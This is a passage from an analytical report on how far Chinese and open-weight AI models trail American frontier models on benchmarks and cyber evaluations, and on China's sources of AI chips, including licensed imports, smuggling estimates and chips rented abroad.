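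The March date depends on counting OpenAI's Pro models, which use more compute on each answer. Without them, the first American model to reach Kimi K3's score would be GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, and the lag would be 2.8 months. Uncertainty in Kimi K3's score matters about as much. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for it runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the American scores are held fixed, that allows a lag of about three to seven months, which excludes "weeks", though not by much.

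Epoch AI's later score is nearly two points higher than the preliminary one scaling01 used for the early estimate, but it still falls between the scores of the same two American models, so the estimated lag is unchanged.

#### What the leaderboards measured

The strongest evidence for parity came from web design. On Arena's Frontend Code leaderboard, Kimi K3 scored 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Kimi K3's page to Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time. No Chinese model had led this leaderboard before. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an AI investor who advised the White House, called the result concerning and used it to argue against regulating American developers.

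Kimi K3 also came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Flanders-China, an average task in that index cost $0.95 with Kimi K3, $1.06 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 with Fable 5. A buyer with ordinary programming or office work could therefore have good reason to choose the Chinese model, even if it was several months behind.

Moonshot's own results looked better still. Of the 35 benchmarks it published, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, while none tested hacking, biology or chemistry and hardly any tested serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran its FrontierMath problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. However, scaling01 placed Kimi K3 at the frontier alongside Fable 5 in writing fast code for GPUs, a skill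 directly useful to a developer short of chips.

#### The British and American cyber tests

A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3's hacking ability. One test, called "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier.

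Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it before, and the best two were much more reliable, succeeding in six and seven attempts out of ten. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, though the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

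The second test, ExploitBench, contains 41 real security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, passing milestones that range from reproducing a crash to running code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 never reached the last and most severe milestone in 41 attempts, while the strongest models reached it an average of 20 times. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a model with even a 7 percent success rate would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 41 independent attempts.

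The score of zero overstates the gap because it leaves out the earlier milestones. With all milestones counted, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 also got six steps further in the network test than a Chinese model released only a month earlier.

These results are good evidence that Kimi K3 had not caught up in hacking, and they would be hard to explain if it had matched the American models in every area. They are weaker evidence about its general capability, since hacking had been a weak area for earlier Chinese models too. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability. The public used versions with those safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an ordinary user seeking help with hacking, the practical difference was therefore probably smaller than the difference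 in scores.

#### Whether Kimi K3 broke the trend

The blogger thezvi argued in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so a model of that quality was due around then. Epoch AI later revised the score upward, which weakens this argument a little. Kimi K3 scored almost 4 points higher than the best previous Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which was only two months old.

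After Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4 points on 2 August, and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 155.2 on 13 August. Both scored higher than any Chinese model before Kimi K3.

### The autumn of 2026

Epoch AI's September scores do not cover the most recent models, so the rest of the series is less certain. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3, which improved on GLM-5.2 through further training alone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 had scored three points lower in July.

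Major Chinese releases then stopped for about three months. Z.ai ended the pause on 23 November with GLM-5.4, which it first offered to subscribers of its coding service, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). The model has 750 billion parameters and runs each word through the same block of layers several times, which lets a smaller model do more computation per word. Z.ai said this made it perform like a model with two to three trillion parameters. But 송 (2026) noted in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* that the company published supporting figures only for a 30-billion-parameter test model.

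Before GLM-5.4 launched, the Chinese technology site 快科技 wrote in *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) that the model could not yet surpass the flagship models of the three leading American developers. The site expected a larger model, GLM-5.5, in December and thought it might match the leaders in some uses.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. These releases widened the score gap between American and Chinese models but did not by themselves lengthen the lag. If no Chinese model had passed Kimi K3's ECI score by 23 November, the lag would have grown from 4.4 to 8.6 months simply because time had gone by. That would fit Ahmed's warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 may already have passed that score,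 in which case the lag is shorter.

### Testing the three readings of "frozen"

Chinese models have clearly kept improving. The best Chinese score rose from 117 at the end of 2023 to 157 in July 2026, 31 points above GPT-4's score. After R1, Chinese developers raised the best Chinese score eleven times up to and including Kimi K3, about once every seven weeks.

It is harder to test whether the lag has grown, because it rises every day until a new Chinese model cuts it. Measuring it only on the days of Chinese releases understates how far behind Chinese models were. The table below averages the lag over every day. Each day's lag is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese score as of that day. The calculation requires a full match, while Epoch AI allows a one-point tolerance, so the figures differ somewhat.

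| Period | Average lag (months) | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11.3 | 3.0 | 18.2 |
| 2025 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| January to August 2026 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 9.4 |

The lag more than halved between 2024 and 2025, mainly because Chinese developers finally passed GPT-4. It then grew by about six weeks. Moonshot's release of Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026 cut the lag from 9.4 months to 5.7. It had been 1.1 months a year earlier, so the figures just before the release could have suggested that the controls were starting to work. Each time a later Chinese model caught up with a more recent American one, the lag fell to between 4 and 5.5 months.

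This record does not establish that the lag is growing steadily, though slow growth remains possible. A rise of six weeks is smaller than the uncertainty in Kimi K3's lag alone, and starting the comparison just after R1 would exaggerate any later growth. The score gap has moved between about 3 and 11 points since January 2025, with no clear trend. The long autumn pause before GLM-5.4 could be the start of a real change, but one pause is too little evidence to tell.

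The evidence fits a fixed order, with American models ahead of Chinese ones. On Epoch AI's scores, no Chinese model has ever held first place, and Kimi K3 was still 5 points behind Fable 5. State of AI reasonably proposes that the order will have changed when a Chinese laboratory reaches first place on a major leaderboard of general capability and stays there after routine updates. A lead in web design is too narrow to count. scaling01 projected from the trends in July that Chinese models would take the lead on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but did not project a Chinese lead on Epoch's ECI.

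#### New developers

The ranking of individual companies has been much less stable. DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI were all founded in 2023, after the first controls. By the summer of 2025, xAI's Grok 4 was within a point of the best American model. A year later, Kimi K3, from Beijing-based Moonshot, scored higher than anything xAI or Meta had released, and marginally higher than Google's best model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had models that were clearly better.

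Newcomers have had less success reaching the very top. Every frontier model since GPT-4 has come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, all of which were active before October 2022. The controls cannot explain why xAI has never displaced them, since it is American and could buy as many chips as it could afford. Advantages of an early start, such as experienced staff and income from existing users, may matter as well as chips.

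No company in China has kept the lead for long. Between the releases of R1 and Kimi K3, the developer with the best Chinese score changed ten times, among DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Some of the leads were too small to be statistically meaningful, but the frequent changes show how close the four companies were. In April, McGuire also judged the competitive gap within China to be much narrower than the gap with the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three champions with a "rotating cast of dozens" in China. "Dozens" is an overstatement if it refers to the leading group, but a policy that held back any one of the four would still have left three others at nearly the same level.

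## How far openly released models trail closed ones

Most countries have no developer near the frontier, but people in any of them can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, or weights. No chip rule governs who may copy published weights. The chip controls restrict hardware, and the diffusion rule would have required licences to export parameters only for closed models. A country that can run the best open-weight model is therefore no further behind the frontier than that model is, even if it has never trained a model.

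### General capability

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It drew one line through the best open scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and another through the best scores of any model, then averaged the time between the lines over all capability levels.

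The lag varied widely around that average. DeepSeek's V2 trailed GPT-4 by 14 months, but in July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Open models stayed level until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. Llama is American, which helps explain why the average lag for open-weight models was only half that for Chinese models.

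Epoch AI found that openly released models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. This is weak evidence that the gap has widened, because the newer figure averages over days while the older one averages over capability levels, and four months is well within the older figure's confidence interval. The average score gap hardly changed, rising from 7 points to 8.

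In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found that the average open-weight lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other benchmarks it had grown moderately. He had first fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which projected that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026, but he did not trust that forecast.

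*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 93 days as of 3 December. It used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The best model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

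Raschka also calculated how far behind several well-known models were on the day their weights became public:

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Weights public | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | late July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

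The four models that led the open field show no lasting trend in the lag, but they are flagship releases and leave out a period between them when open models progressed slowly. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) measured the lag for all 23 open models that had beaten every earlier open model on the Intelligence Index. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half months.

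Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro by 23 October 2026, when Constantin (2026) reported on it in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The pause in major Chinese releases therefore lasted about two months, not three. Fable 5.1 scores 166 on the ECI, 9 points more than Kimi K3. Even if Kimi K3.1 Pro does somewhat worse on the ECI than on Raschka's index, it probably kept the Chinese lag well below the 8.6 months that a longer pause would have produced.

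#### Differences between tasks

The lag depends more on the choice of tests than on the choice of month. yaroslavvb put DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the DeepSeek model's ECI score put it 8.5 months behind. The Intelligence Index gives more weight than the ECI to coding and agent work, where open models have gained most. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months in September 2026 on Epoch's spatial reasoning test, which uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The comparison of 17 benchmarks also found a longer lag on private benchmarks than on public ones.

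Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, compared open and closed models using results from METR, an evaluation group. METR estimates the length of the tasks, measured in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the open-weight lag on this measure at about 4.4 months. At any given time, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would catch up in about 11 months if both rates held. Dborin's forecast is a good reason not to count on that.

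Open models were further behind in some kinds of office work. Mozilla cites a test in which models must find several facts scattered through a very long document. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 percent. On professional tasks graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, meaning graders would prefer Claude's work about 63 percent of the time.

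#### Catching up in cycles

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using a single trend line to describe the gap. They divide the record into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. Each began when a leading laboratory took the lead with a new method, and the gap then closed as others learned to copy it. They tested each era's models on benchmarks from that era and measured how long open models took to match the era's first closed model.

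In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

Three eras are very few to establish a trend, and the researchers chose the starting models and benchmarks themselves. The closed laboratories had also sped up, from releasing a leading model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era to every 51 days in the agent era. At those rates, they would have released about two more models in the 8.5 months open models took to match o1-preview, and about three in the 4.8 months open models took to pass Opus 4.5. Open models were reaching a given level sooner, but they were no fewer releases behind the newest closed model.

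The evidence indicates that openly released models have consistently trailed closed ones in general capability by roughly three to six months since early 2025. The gap is smaller in coding and larger in several other areas. Cloutier and colleagues warn against relying on benchmarks alone. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work.

### Hacking

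Governments closely watch how far open models lag in hacking ability, because the lag is the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The older range comes from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail.

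The lower end of the new range comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a weak cipher. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. CAISI also estimated GLM-5.2's lag at four months.

The upper end of the estimated gap comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these is "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that UK AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was itself below the frontier in hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it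 loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

Two other estimates fall within AISI's range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks, had found a lag of 5.7 months in the spring. In October Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave Epoch AI's estimate, based on a version of the ECI that covers only hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the scores behind it:

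| Model | Type | Released | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | August 2026 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | by October 2026 | 171 |

AISI's estimate of four to seven months and Epoch AI's of six to seven were measured differently, so the change does not show that open models have lost ground. AISI measured the time between releases, while Epoch AI counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3 came out. Counted from its release in August, GLM-5.3 was roughly four to five months behind. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

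AISI had cautioned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat the large jump that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April. About four months later, the open model GLM-5.3 came within two points of GPT-5.5, nearly matching its jump.

The next open models may not keep up in hacking, though, because their developers can leave that skill out. Constantin reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If GLM-5.3 was still the best open model for hacking in early December, the lag had grown to between seven and nine months. A lag that grew for this reason would be weak evidence about whether developers were short of chips.

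### What a downloader still needs

A model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, on the main website for sharing AI models, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a format that uses 4 bits for each. A byte is 8 bits, so the weights take up:

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The model's files total 1.54 terabytes, according to a user on Hugging Face, so holding them requires 11 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Ten chips could just hold the weights at 4 bits per parameter, but the MXFP4 format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 32 parameters, which brings the average to 4.25 bits and the total to 1.49 terabytes. Moonshot probably also stored some parts of the model more precisely.

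People with smaller machines often shrink a model by rounding its parameters to 4 bits. The same user pointed out that this wouldn't make Kimi K3 any smaller, because Moonshot already trained and released it at that precision.

Running Kimi K3 takes much less calculation than its size suggests, because it is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its layers contain 896 separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and use 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion parameters, about 4 percent, are active at a time. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay in memory.

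| Model | Memory for the weights | H200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 at exactly 4 bits | 1.40 terabytes | 10 |
| Kimi K3 as released | 1.54 terabytes | 11 |
| Kimi K3 with its experts cut to 2.5 bits | about 0.9 terabytes | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b at 4 bits | about 0.06 terabytes | 1 |

H200s usually come in servers of eight, so a buyer would need two to run the released version, leaving 0.7 terabytes of memory for the text the model is working on. Those sixteen chips are 0.03 percent of the 50,000 that the diffusion rule would have let a middle-tier country import over three years. Even a strict cap would not have kept such a country from running Kimi K3, though it could have limited how many people used it at once.

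The third row describes QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a version compressed by rounding its parameters so that it runs on a single server of eight H200s. Rounding this coarsely usually makes a model less accurate.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, runs on a single chip. In May 2026 Epoch AI scored it at 140.8, about the level of DeepSeek's original R1. It trails Kimi K3 by 16 or 17 points, or about 14 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Smaller models run on a gaming computer, and in August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best of these trailed the frontier by a year or less.

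Mozilla found a similar trade-off in September 2026. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below it. The single-GPU gap is large, given that Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the index in June.

Anyone who downloads an open model also needs people who can keep the system running. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27 percent named the cost of infrastructure or compute as a challenge, the most common answer. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on poor software tools.

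People without suitable hardware can rent access to an open model from a hosting company. Any company with enough chips can usually offer the same model, so the model's users depend less on a single provider. Hosting is already a large business. According to Cloutier and colleagues, one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026.

### Dependence on Chinese publishers

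Open weights free a country from American chip rules, but make its progress depend on the few companies that publish them. OpenRouter passes users' requests to many models. Mozilla reports that eight of the service's ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, but Chinese models also lead other open models in capability.

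By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the frontier. As a rough estimate, the open-weight lag would therefore have been about six months instead of three if only American models had been available. Ergo's weights had been public for only two days, and the American lag was probably longer before that.

If the Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, existing copies would keep working, but the open-weight lag would grow by a month every month, as in the "halted progress" reading, until another publisher released a better model than the last Chinese one. The companies could have commercial reasons to stop. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, and Z.ai first offered GLM-5.4 to paying subscribers. Competition among the Chinese developers makes a complete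 stop less likely, since any of them could win users by continuing to publish.

American policy is a second risk. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 Washington debated banning open models and decided against it. A ban could have stopped American companies from publishing or hosting them, but would have had little effect on copies already abroad.

People who download an open model also cannot rebuild it from scratch. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with full instructions for recreating its training data. Developers can train a downloaded model further, as several of those building national models have done, but they depend on the original publisher for the next generation.

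### Withdrawal of closed models

A closed model runs on computers that its developer or a partner controls, so a government can order it switched off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind the government's review of new models disclaims any licensing requirement.

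The withdrawal lasted 19 days, too short to have much effect on any country's lag. But it showed that foreign customers can lose access to a frontier model even if they have paid for it and need no chips of their own. No one can withdraw an open model this way. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 that same month, and neither Z.ai nor any government can recall the copies.

AISI considers this permanence dangerous when a model is good at hacking, because the developer can no longer monitor or ban users or repair the model's safeguards. But American oversight falls mainly on closed models. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some of them for hacking risks but does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

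## Where Chinese developers get their chips

Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that the United States has tried to keep short of chips since October 2022. Those companies have drawn on five sources of computing power: chips bought before the controls, chips they could still buy legally afterwards, smuggled chips, chips rented in data centres abroad, and chips made in China. Nobody publishes a full count, so researchers estimate the totals from customs records, sales figures, court cases and press reports. They usually give these totals in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power.

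### China's share of the world's compute

On 27 October 2026 Epoch AI released a tracker of AI chip imports based on customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so most chips cross a border on the way to their buyers.

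The American share is still growing. 何 reports that it reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. China's share is larger when measured by number of chips, at about 18 percent of the world's total. If both figures are right, the average AI chip in China must have about half the processing power of the average chip elsewhere.

The tracker counts chips by location, but Epoch AI also counts them by owner. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Their share had been falling, and each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than all of them combined. The figure leaves out smuggled chips, which probably explain most of the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

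A common summary divides the chips inside China into rough thirds: Chinese-made, legally imported and smuggled. The smuggled third comes from Epoch AI's April 2026 report on smuggling, not from the import tracker. Its median estimate was 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's figures also imply that China had legally imported or produced about 1.2 million. Combining the two shows how uncertain the third is:

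| Smuggling estimate | Smuggled chips (H100 equivalents) | China's total with 1.2 million legal and Chinese-made | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

The even split of the other two thirds is less certain. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, reportedly produced 200,000 in 2024, and American officials thought it could make no more than about 200,000 in 2025. Even if every one of these chips matched an H100, they would equal only a fifth of the median total. Chinese-made chips could make up a third only if Huawei made more than the officials believed or smaller firms such as Cambricon made the rest.

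ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates all the compute that Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent abroad. It arrives at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (90 percent range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or 14 percent of the roughly 20 million that the leading designers had sold. A companion article estimated how much compute Chinese companies need and reached almost the same number. The two writers did not compare results until they had finished, but the companion article describes its method as partly guesswork and warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

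By any of these measures, the United States has several times as much compute as China, and the gap is growing. Chinese models were about half a year behind American ones in 2026, and that lag had not clearly grown. The controls are not the only reason for the gap in compute. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they might have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

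### Chips bought legally

The chips that Chinese companies stockpiled before October 2022 mattered most in the first two years of the controls. The best-known stockpile belonged to High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and contained about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. An A100 has a little under a third of the processing power of its successor, the H100, so the stockpile was equivalent to about 3,000 H100s. That is less than 0.2 percent of the median estimate for China at the end of 2025, which is 1.9 million H100 equivalents. Larger companies probably held more, but chips of that age can no longer account for much of China's compute.

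Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the October 2022 rule, which restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. The company kept the H100's processor but cut the link speed by more than half. Developers training on thousands of H800s had to work around the slow links, but each chip calculated as fast as an H100. In October 2023 BIS removed the link-speed test and judged chips by processing power alone, which restricted the H800 too.

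The H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, has only about 15 percent of the H100's processing power, but it has more memory and can read from it faster. That makes the H20 poor at training but good at inference, because a chip generating an answer spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. A million H20s would have the processing power of only 150,000 H100s, so counting chips makes China's position look much better than measuring compute does.

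#### The H200 licences

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for the H200, its equivalents and anything weaker. This went much further than the H20 licences of 2025, because the H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of an H20. It matches the H100 in processing power and has more and faster memory.

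The rule published in the Federal Register sets several conditions. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must certify that American buyers have enough supply and that production for China will not use factory capacity they need for similar or better chips. The Chinese buyer must show adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip's performance.

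The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which favours stricter controls, expected large sales. It reported that Beijing had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, that more than 400,000 chips could reach China's leading AI firms, and that Chinese cloud providers had ordered hundreds of thousands more. It also quoted Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, as saying that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

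Most of those chips have not arrived, and the Chinese government is now the obstacle. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several major internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Even if ten companies had received that many, the total would have been 100,000, a quarter of the 400,000 that the committee expected.

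American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an exporter needs the same licence to ship there as to the mainland. If the Reuters figure is right, the stockpile equals half of all the compute that China had legally imported or produced by the end of 2025. If Beijing saw American controls as the main threat to its AI companies, it would have good reason to let the stockpile in. It has probably judged that its chipmakers need a protected market more than its model developers need H200s. Part of the shortage in late 2026 was therefore China's choice, and critics should not blame the American controls for that part.

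Nvidia halted its own sales to China in November 2026. Chinese companies can buy two weaker Nvidia chips, the L20 and L2, which fall just below the export limits. However, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that their sales had been relatively small.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. First, it started with a database of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, which totaled almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, equal to a quarter of what China had legally imported or produced. It lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for shipments that journalists and investigators had missed. Second, it estimated the size of China's resale market from the number of known sellers and the size of their deals.

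The two approaches' ranges overlap substantially, which is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on press investigations and so could share the same errors. The estimates also depend heavily on the correction for unnoticed shipments, since the median estimate is more than twice the sum of all the allegations.

Other estimates are similar in size. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?* for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. She compares that to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

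Trade statistics provide a partial check that does not depend on journalists' reporting. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If each chip costs about $40,000, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 80,000 chips, an eighth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, so the discrepancy is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

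The cases that reach court are usually far smaller. In August 2025, for example, American prosecutors charged two people over chips worth tens of millions of dollars, perhaps one or two thousand chips at the same price. In 2026, The Information published an investigation into alleged sales of Nvidia chips to China worth more than $7 billion. The scandal that followed involves Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the remote-access rule of November 2026 as the first policy response to the scandal.

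Smuggling appears to have grown over time. The researchers Grunewald and Fist earlier estimated it at over 100,000 A100s and H100s, a figure Epoch AI drew on. The newer totals are several times as large, but they cover a longer period and use better data, so the growth may be smaller than it looks. None of these estimates covers 2026.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad and use them over the internet. This was the largest gap in the controls until November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS had required a licence since November 2023 for shipments of advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

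The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese firms were training their most advanced models this way and using Chinese chips mainly for simpler inference work. Alibaba was reportedly training its newest Qwen models in Southeast Asia. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reportedly using about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion.

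A B200 has a little over twice the processing power of an H100, so ByteDance's chips would equal roughly 80,000 H100s. That one project would exceed the diffusion rule's basic three-year cap of 50,000 for a middle-tier country such as Malaysia.

Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese developers rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that American cloud providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022, and that they publish no figure for Chinese customers. Subtracting the 1.9 million inside China from ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million would leave about 900,000 rented abroad. This is barely more than a guess, because the low end of ChinaTalk's range, 1.8 million, would leave none. The lack of data also affects every comparison of national shares, because the import tracker counts a chip in Malaysia as Malaysian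 regardless of who uses it.

#### The remote-access rule

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" in third countries. BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an export control.

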